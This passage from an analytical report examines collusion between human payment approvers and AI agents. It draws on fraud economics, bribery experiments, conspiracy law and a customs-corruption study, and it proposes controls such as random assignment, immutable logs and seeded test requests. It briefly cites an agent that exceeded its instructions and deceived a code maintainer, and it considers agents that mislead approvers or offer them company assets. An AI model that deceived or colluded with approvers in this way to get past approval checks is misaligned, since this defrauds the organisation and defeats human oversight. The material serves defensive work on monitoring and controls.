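None of the evidence above documents such a case. The maintainer in AISI's account refused, the operators OWASP describes were misled, and Köbis and colleagues say their experiments left out the possibility of collusion. The AISI incident comes closest, because the agent went beyond its instructions and worked hard to win the maintainer's approval. The maintainer would have knowingly helped the agent if they had recognised the code as malicious and accepted it anyway.

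### How the cases compare with ordinary fraud

| | Two-person fraud | Tool use | Manipulation | Drift | Knowing help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Gain for both | Approver's gain | Attacker's gain or the agent's task | Rewards for speed | Approver's gain or sympathy, and the agent's aim |
| What each side offers | Access, a share of the money, silence | Agent: work. Approver: instructions and approval | Agent: false reasons. Approver: approval given in error | Easy requests in return for quick approvals | Agent: work, information or money. Approver: approval or access |
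| Secrecy | Both must stay silent | Approver must hide the purpose | Agent hides the truth from the approver | No secret | Approver hides the reason, and the agent may or may not |
| Records | Often few, since people can talk in private | Instructions and actions | The misleading request | Short reviews and few refusals | Conversations and approvals |
| Fear of punishment | Both | Approver only | Only a human attacker, if there is one | Little on either side | Approver only |
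| Scale | Limited by recruitment | One approver, many payments | One model, many approvers | Whole teams | One model, any approver willing to help |
| Chance of betrayal | Either person may confess | No partner to confess, but the log may reveal it | Approver may raise the alarm | No pact to betray | Approver may confess, and the agent may disclose it |

Punishment still deters the human approver. In ACFE's study, 68% of perpetrators lost their jobs. Organisations referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction. The deterrent is weaker for owners and executives, 12% of whom received no internal punishment, compared with 2% of ordinary employees. This is a problem for graded approval, which tends to have senior people approve the largest payments.

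When an agent replaces a human accomplice, the main advantage for the company is that it can keep a record of the planning. Two employees can plan a theft in an unrecorded conversation, but an agent needs instructions, which the company can save. Köbis and colleagues also suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. The company loses this advantage if the approver can edit the log or plan the fraud with a private AI account, and even a complete log won't help if every instruction in it looks like routine work.

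When an approver colludes with an agent instead of a clerk, the company loses a possible witness. A clerk who declines to join a fraud may report it, and one who joins may later confess in return for leniency. An agent gains nothing by confessing, but it might still answer an auditor's questions truthfully, since it has no reason to protect the approver unless it needs her to achieve its own aim.

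Scale is where manipulation departs furthest from ordinary fraud. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI persuader doesn't tire, has no reputation to protect and often costs less per conversation than a person. Suppose a misleading explanation works on only 5% of approvers. A fraudster who tries it on one approver has a 5% chance of success. An agent that tries it on 50 will succeed at least once with probability

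1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

This assumes that the approvers decide independently and that those who refuse don't warn the others. If the tenth approver raises an alarm that stops the agent, its chance of success over those ten attempts is about 40%. An approver who refuses a suspicious request without telling anyone leaves the agent free to try a colleague.

### Why an approver with an agent may be a lone offender

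According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, prosecutors who charge conspiracy must show that the defendant knowingly joined an agreement to break the law and intended the crime to happen. Carelessness isn't enough, so the charge doesn't cover an approver who has drifted into lax reviewing or one whom an agent has deceived.

Cases where the approver uses the agent as a tool or knowingly helps it raise a harder problem, because the approver's only partner is software. *§ 29.04 Conspiracy*, from an American criminal-law textbook, describes the essence of an agreement as communion with "a mind and will outside" oneself. Under the traditional common-law rule, at least two parties must each intend the crime, so a person whose only partner is an undercover officer pretending to agree has not committed conspiracy. An approver whose only partner is an agent would seem to be in the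 same position.

The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #12* proposes adding this rule to District of Columbia law by requiring that the defendant "and at least one other person" meet the elements of the offence. The proposal is not in force.

In Indiana, one party's criminal intent can be enough for conspiracy, so a person can conspire with a police decoy, according to Saylor Academy's *Conspiracy*. This textbook chapter cites the state's code as of January 2011. The rule seems to bring an approver who colludes with an AI agent closer to conspiracy. But a decoy is human, and under the chapter's definition the agreement still needs two or more parties, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that software can be one of them.

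Asil and Wollmann argue in *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?* (2024) that a machine can help form an illegal agreement. In their example, one company's AI model proposes price-fixing to a rival's pricing manager, who accepts, and the model then raises its company's price. They argue that this meets the requirements for agreement and intent under the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, and could make both firms and the manager criminally liable. The example involves two separate companies that the law can hold responsible, whereas an approver and an agent inside one company don't supply a second party in the same way.

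An approver who steals through an agent can still face charges of theft or fraud. The difference from ordinary fraud may matter most when someone discovers the plan early. In a Saylor Academy example about a planned poisoning, buying rat poison is too small a step to count as an attempt, but would probably support a conspiracy charge. By the same reasoning, two employees who agree to steal and register a shell company may already have committed conspiracy, while an approver who registers one with only an agent's help may not have gone far enough for an attempt.

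Under the English doctrine of innocent agency, the planner of a crime is the principal offender when someone else carries it out without knowing the relevant facts (Help Net Security, *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*). If a thief uses a hijacked agent to deceive an approver, the thief could be the principal and the approver innocent. If the agent devised the deception itself, as in AISI's test, there may be no human planner, and current law can't prosecute the agent. This problem doesn't arise when a second employee knowingly joins in, because the two people can be guilty of conspiring with each other whatever the agent's legal status.

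## Deterring and detecting collusion

An approver who steals with an AI agent's help may legally have no accomplice, but her employer still has the old problem of relying on reports from someone who could gain by hiding what she saw. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation with three levels. A principal owns the business, a worker (whom economists call the agent) does the work, and a supervisor watches the worker and reports to the principal.

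In one of Tirole's examples, an engineer samples the pieces a worker has made and tells the firm how many are faulty. If the firm can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, it can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed salary, since he gains nothing by lying. If the worker can pay him secretly, the engineer will undercount the faults. If, in addition, the firm can observe only that the pieces arrived, his reports are worthless and it would do better not to employ him.

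At an approval gate, the company is the principal, the approver is the supervisor, and the worker is whoever proposes the payment.

### What keeps an approver honest

Suppose a clerk has prepared a fraudulent payment of *V* and the approver has noticed. If she reports him, he loses the money and suffers a penalty *P*. If she stays silent, an audit still catches the fraud with probability *q*. He will therefore pay at most (1 − *q*) × (*V* + *P*) for her silence.

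A bribe usually loses value on the way, because the two have to hide it or turn it into favours. If each dollar he spends is worth *k* dollars to her, his best offer is worth *k* times his limit. Against it she weighs her reward for reporting, *R*, and the penalty *F* that she would suffer if the audit caught them. She stays honest if

*R* + *q* × *F* ≥ *k* × (1 − *q*) × (*V* + *P*).

For example, suppose a clerk and an approver could collude on a $20,000 payment, with a 20% chance of detection. The penalty is equivalent to losing $30,000 for the clerk and $80,000 for the approver, and bribes lose half their value when paid. The clerk would pay a bribe of up to $40,000, which is worth $20,000 to the approver. The approver's expected penalty is $16,000, so the company has to make an honest report worth at least $4,000 to her.

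Doubling the clerk's penalty makes collusion harder to deter. He would now pay up to $64,000 for the approver's silence, and the reward she needs rises to $16,000. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found the same effect in a model of managers and auditors. A heavier penalty may still discourage clerks from starting a fraud, but it gives those who have started more reason to buy silence. Better detection has no such drawback. With a 40% chance of detection and the original penalties, the clerk's best offer is worth $15,000 to the approver, less than her expected penalty of $32,000, so she needs no reward.

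Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 participants in nine countries, in which bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present. The paper attributes the fall to people's belief that the monitor would expose them. A company that audits its approvers should therefore tell them about the audits.

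### When the worker is software

| Assumption in the model | Does it hold for an AI agent? |
|---|---|
| The company sees less than the approver | Yes, though a complete log narrows the gap |
| The approver responds to rewards and penalties | Yes |
| The worker wants a wage and dislikes effort | No |
| The worker fears punishment | No, so *P* is zero |
| The worker has something to offer | Only what its access allows |
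| Each side can count on the other next time | Only if the agent keeps a memory or behaves predictably |

An agent that doesn't fear punishment has less reason to buy silence. With *P* at zero, the clerk's $40,000 limit would fall to $16,000. But the formula assumes that a briber spends his own money, and an agent would be spending the company's. It could offer anything it has access to, so value limits also restrict bribes. The limits suggested earlier for the invented agent would let it send at most $2,000 a month to any one account without review, so it couldn't offer an approver much cash. Confidential files and access rights need limits too, because an agent could offer those instead.

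Tirole expects most hidden rewards to be something other than money. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in which people could cheat when reporting their own results and a leader could choose whether to check. People saw leaders who checked them less often as more moral, competent and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in a later game. An approver who accepts an agent's requests with little checking could earn similar goodwill from colleagues whose work depends on the agent, even if the agent offers her nothing.

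If the approver is simply using an obedient agent as a tool, nobody has to bribe her.

### The missing accomplice

Suppose an audit finds a fraud 20% of the time, and a human accomplice independently gives it away 15% of the time. The fraud stays hidden only if both fail to expose it, so the chance of detection is

1 − 0.80 × 0.85 = 32%.

With an agent in the accomplice's place, it is 20%. The approver also has nobody to share the money with. For the same $20,000 payment and $80,000 penalty, and assuming that she keeps her share only if nobody finds out, the change looks like this:

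| | With a clerk who takes half | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 32% | 20% |
| Approver's expected gain | $6,800 | $16,000 |
| Approver's expected penalty | $25,600 | $16,000 |
| Net | −$18,800 | $0 |

A fraud that previously carried a clear expected loss now breaks even. To bring detection back to 32%, the agent's records or its own reports would have to expose 15% of the frauds that the audit misses. A reviewer could do this by reading the instructions behind 30% of approved payments and recognising half of the frauds among them. But because the approver no longer has to share the proceeds, detection would have to reach about 39% to deter her as strongly as before.

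These figures are invented. The 15% contribution is worth less if the reviewer and the auditor rely on the same log and miss the same frauds, but a company that keeps complete records of the agent's instructions could do much better than 15%.

### Assigning requests at random

Random assignment makes it hard to arrange who will review a request. A company with 20 approvers has 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 possible pairs, and if two of the approvers are corrupt, only one pair consists of both. Assume again that each honest approver misses 40% of fraudulent requests and that their misses are independent.

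| Pair drawn | Chance of the draw | Fraudulent requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Both corrupt | 1 in 190 | 100% |
| One corrupt, one honest | 36 in 190 | 40% |
| Both honest | 153 in 190 | 16% |

Overall, 21% of fraudulent requests would get through, compared with 16% if all 20 approvers were honest. Random assignment would prevent most of the damage the corrupt pair could do, and most of the fraud that still got through would be due to honest mistakes.

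The calculation covers only one draw. If every resubmission went to a fresh pair, a fraudulent request would have about a 69% chance of passing within five attempts. A corrected request should therefore go back to the people who refused it, and the system should count refusals against the invoice and the supplier so that rewording a request doesn't reset the count.

The pool of qualified approvers also has to be large enough. If only four people know a supplier well enough to check a change of bank details, and two of them are corrupt, a random draw of two approvers will pick both corrupt ones one time in six. Training more approvers would help more than adding people who can't judge the request.

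Madagascar's customs service shows that random assignment can be subverted, and that comparing actual assignments with chance can reveal it. Its rules called for software to assign import declarations to inspectors at random, allowing for workload. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) compared the actual pairings of inspectors and customs brokers at the main port with what chance would produce. Some pairs occurred far more often than expected, and inspectors assigned in breach of the rules handled 10% of declarations. The declarations in these pairings carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. The researchers estimated that the port would have collected 3% more tax without the scheme. They didn't observe any bribes, but concluded that brokers were probably paying IT staff or the port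 manager to get the inspector they wanted.

The service then handed the draw to an outside organisation, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. The pairings returned after a few months because customs IT staff were withholding some declarations from the draw. The researchers found this by checking whether every registered declaration had reached the outside organisation, and 7.2% had not.

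A company can run the same check daily by matching the requests its agent submitted against those that entered the draw. People who neither approve payments nor operate the agent should control the assignment software.

### Rotation, and what it means for a model

Corrupt partners have to trust each other because they can't enforce their deal in court. Tirole argues that long relationships make such deals easier to enforce, and that this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

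*Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested whether rotating officials reduces bribery, in an experiment at the University of Bonn. In each of 30 rounds, one player, acting as a firm, could send a bribe of up to 9 talers, an invented currency, to another acting as an official. The official could then choose an option that gave the firm 20 more talers, cost the official 6, and took 3 from each of the 16 other players. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would be removed from the experiment without their earnings. The average bribe was 2.93 talers when the same pairs stayed together throughout, and 1.65, or 44% lower, when the computer matched players afresh each round. Officials also chose the harmful option about two thirds less often when pairs changed.

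Later experiments broadly agree. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials were less likely to return a favour to a stranger than to a regular partner.

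Evidence from real workplaces is harder to get because, as Abbink points out, nobody has a reliable measure of corruption before rotation begins, and organisations often introduce rotation after a scandal, when everybody is being careful anyway. The Madagascar data indirectly support rotation, since inspectors who had worked at the port for longer were more likely to take part in the scheme. Rotation also has drawbacks, since new staff need training and a new approver won't recognise a supplier's usual invoices.

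None of these experiments involved AI agents, and rotation may work differently with them. Moving an approver from one copy of a model to another might change nothing, because the second copy can behave like the first and may read the same stored notes. The company would have to clear the agent's memory or replace the model to end the relationship on the agent's side.

Clearing the memory removes any record the agent could use to continue an arrangement. It also destroys evidence, so the company should first save a copy where neither the agent nor the approver can reach it. A new model might share the old one's tendencies if its developer trained it in a similar way. The company would also have to build a new record of reliability before relaxing any approvals. Neither step helps against an approver who uses the agent as a tool, because she can give the same instructions again.

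### Does a second signature reduce bribery?

Organisations often recommend the four-eyes principle as a defence against corruption, but the laboratory evidence is discouraging. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could send money to an official, who could refuse it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return a favour that harmed the public. In some groups, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they disagreed even after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

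If each official had decided independently, a second one should have cut the success rate from 25% to about 6%. Instead it rose.

| Who decided | Corrupt deals that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving as much as one would | 47% |
| Two officials who split the bribe | 42% |

Bribers also sent more when two officials had to split the money, 4.15 units on average compared with about 3.2 for a single official.

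A deal counted as successful only if the official returned the favour, so taking the bribe and doing nothing counted as a failure. Part of the increase may therefore have come from pairs returning the favour more reliably once bribed. Schikora argues that pairs were better at working out that cooperation was profitable over ten rounds, and that arguments about profit crowded out concern for others in their messages.

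Approvers at a company might behave differently, because the players in this laboratory game had neutral instructions and no outsider could catch or punish them. Both officials also received the bribe automatically, whereas a real fraudster has to approach a second approver, who might report it. The officials stayed together for ten rounds, saw each other's choices and could talk before the final decision. Blind review by randomly chosen pairs removes all of these opportunities, but Schikora didn't test it, so the results count more against permanent pairs of signatories than against second signatures in general.

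In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side instead. This made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be to have two people approve its standing instructions. The benefit is uncertain, but instructions change less often than payments, so the extra work would be small.

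A second signature on a payment stops a thief who has no partner. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* includes this four-eyes principle among common anti-corruption measures that critics have called costly, ineffective or even counterproductive, but that criticism is too sweeping for payments. The second signatory should come from another reporting line, which makes a partner harder to find. Two members of the purchasing team may have the same manager, share a bonus and eat lunch together. An approver from finance has none of these ties, and the purchasing manager can't punish her for refusing.

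### Pay and independent audit

A fixed salary removes one reason to approve bad requests, but it doesn't give the approver a reason to refuse a bribe. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a supervisor who misreports what he saw from one who takes money to stop looking. A bonus for speed is worse than a fixed salary because the company itself is then paying the approver to look less carefully.

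Paying for refusals creates the opposite problem, because an approver can earn more by refusing sound requests. It may not be enough to prevent corruption either. The Malagasy inspectors earned about 21 times the country's GDP per head, kept 5 to 20% of the fines they imposed and could win bonuses of up to $1,000 a quarter. In the condition above, *R* was high but the expected penalty was close to zero, since only 6% of inspectors surveyed across the country believed the service punished unethical conduct. For approvers, a modest reward for catching seeded test requests seems safer than a bonus per refusal, because the company knows those requests should be refused.

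Audits raise the expected penalty for collusion, provided the auditor isn't colluding too. In Kofman and Lawarree's model, internal auditors cost nothing extra but may collude, while external auditors cost money but don't. Real external auditors can be corrupt too, but they are less likely to depend on the people they check. A company could let its own staff audit routine approvals and pay outsiders to examine a random sample of the largest ones.

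The auditor also needs evidence that the approver can't suppress. *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (1999) describes "hard" information as, roughly, information that others can verify but the supervisor can hide. For example, an approver can ignore a mismatch between an invoice and a purchase order but can't eliminate it. She can't hide it either if the system copies every request, instruction and supporting document to a log that neither she nor the agent can edit.

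Whoever administers the log needs the same independence. In Madagascar the people who ran the software seem to have been part of the scheme, and the service suspended the head of its IT department. Auditors, like approvers, should read the invoices and bank records before the agent's explanation.

### What approval records can reveal

If approvers normally refuse 3% of requests, the chance that one of them accepts 200 in a row is

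0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%.

A run of 200 approvals without a refusal looks suspicious for a single approver chosen in advance, but less so when a company searches everybody's records. Suppose 20 approvers each review 50 requests a day and normally refuse 3% of them. Over 250 working days they complete 1,250 separate runs of 200, and about three of those will contain no refusals by chance. At a lower refusal rate, such runs are common. A careful approver of the invented agent's requests refuses only 0.3% of them and would approve 200 in a row more than half the time. For that approver, about 2,000 straight approvals, or 40 working days' worth, would be as unlikely as 200 are at a 3% refusal rate.

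An unbroken run of approvals that chance can't explain may mean the approver is corrupt, but it may also have an innocent cause, such as a tired approver or an improved agent.

Pairings of suppliers and approvers are more informative when requests are assigned at random. If a supplier's 200 requests are randomly divided among 20 approvers, each should see about 10. The chance that a particular approver would see 25 or more is less than 1 in 30,000, so if one does, somebody should find out how the requests reached her. Following the method used in Madagascar, the company should then check whether those requests were riskier than others and whether she treated them more leniently. An approver who handles one supplier often because she speaks its language would probably show neither pattern.

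Ordinary performance figures can hide the worst offenders. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, a summary by three of the researchers, reports that the most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues. They had arranged to handle the most valuable shipments, which yielded a lot of tax even after the fraud. The two most corrupt inspectors accounted for most of the losses, so even when the average loss across a team of approvers is modest, one or two of them may be a serious problem.

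Seeded test requests can help to separate fatigue from collusion. A tired approver misses bad requests of every kind, while a colluding approver is lax only with those she wants to help. Suppose the company gives each approver 20 tests in the names of ordinary suppliers and 20 in the name of the supplier under suspicion:

| Approver | Ordinary tests refused | Tests from the suspected supplier refused |
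|---|---|---|
| Careful | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Tired | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Colluding | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

If an approver had the same underlying catch rate for both kinds, a gap as large as the one in the last row would appear by chance about once in 900 times. Before accusing anyone, the company should give the same tests to other approvers, because the second set may be harder.

A good score on the test requests is weak evidence of honesty, because a colluding approver who knows which real request to expect can refuse every test, including those that carry her partner's name. The company would then have to compare her approvals with what auditors later find. If she scores well on tests but auditors keep finding fraudulent payments to one supplier among the requests she approved, fatigue is probably not the reason.
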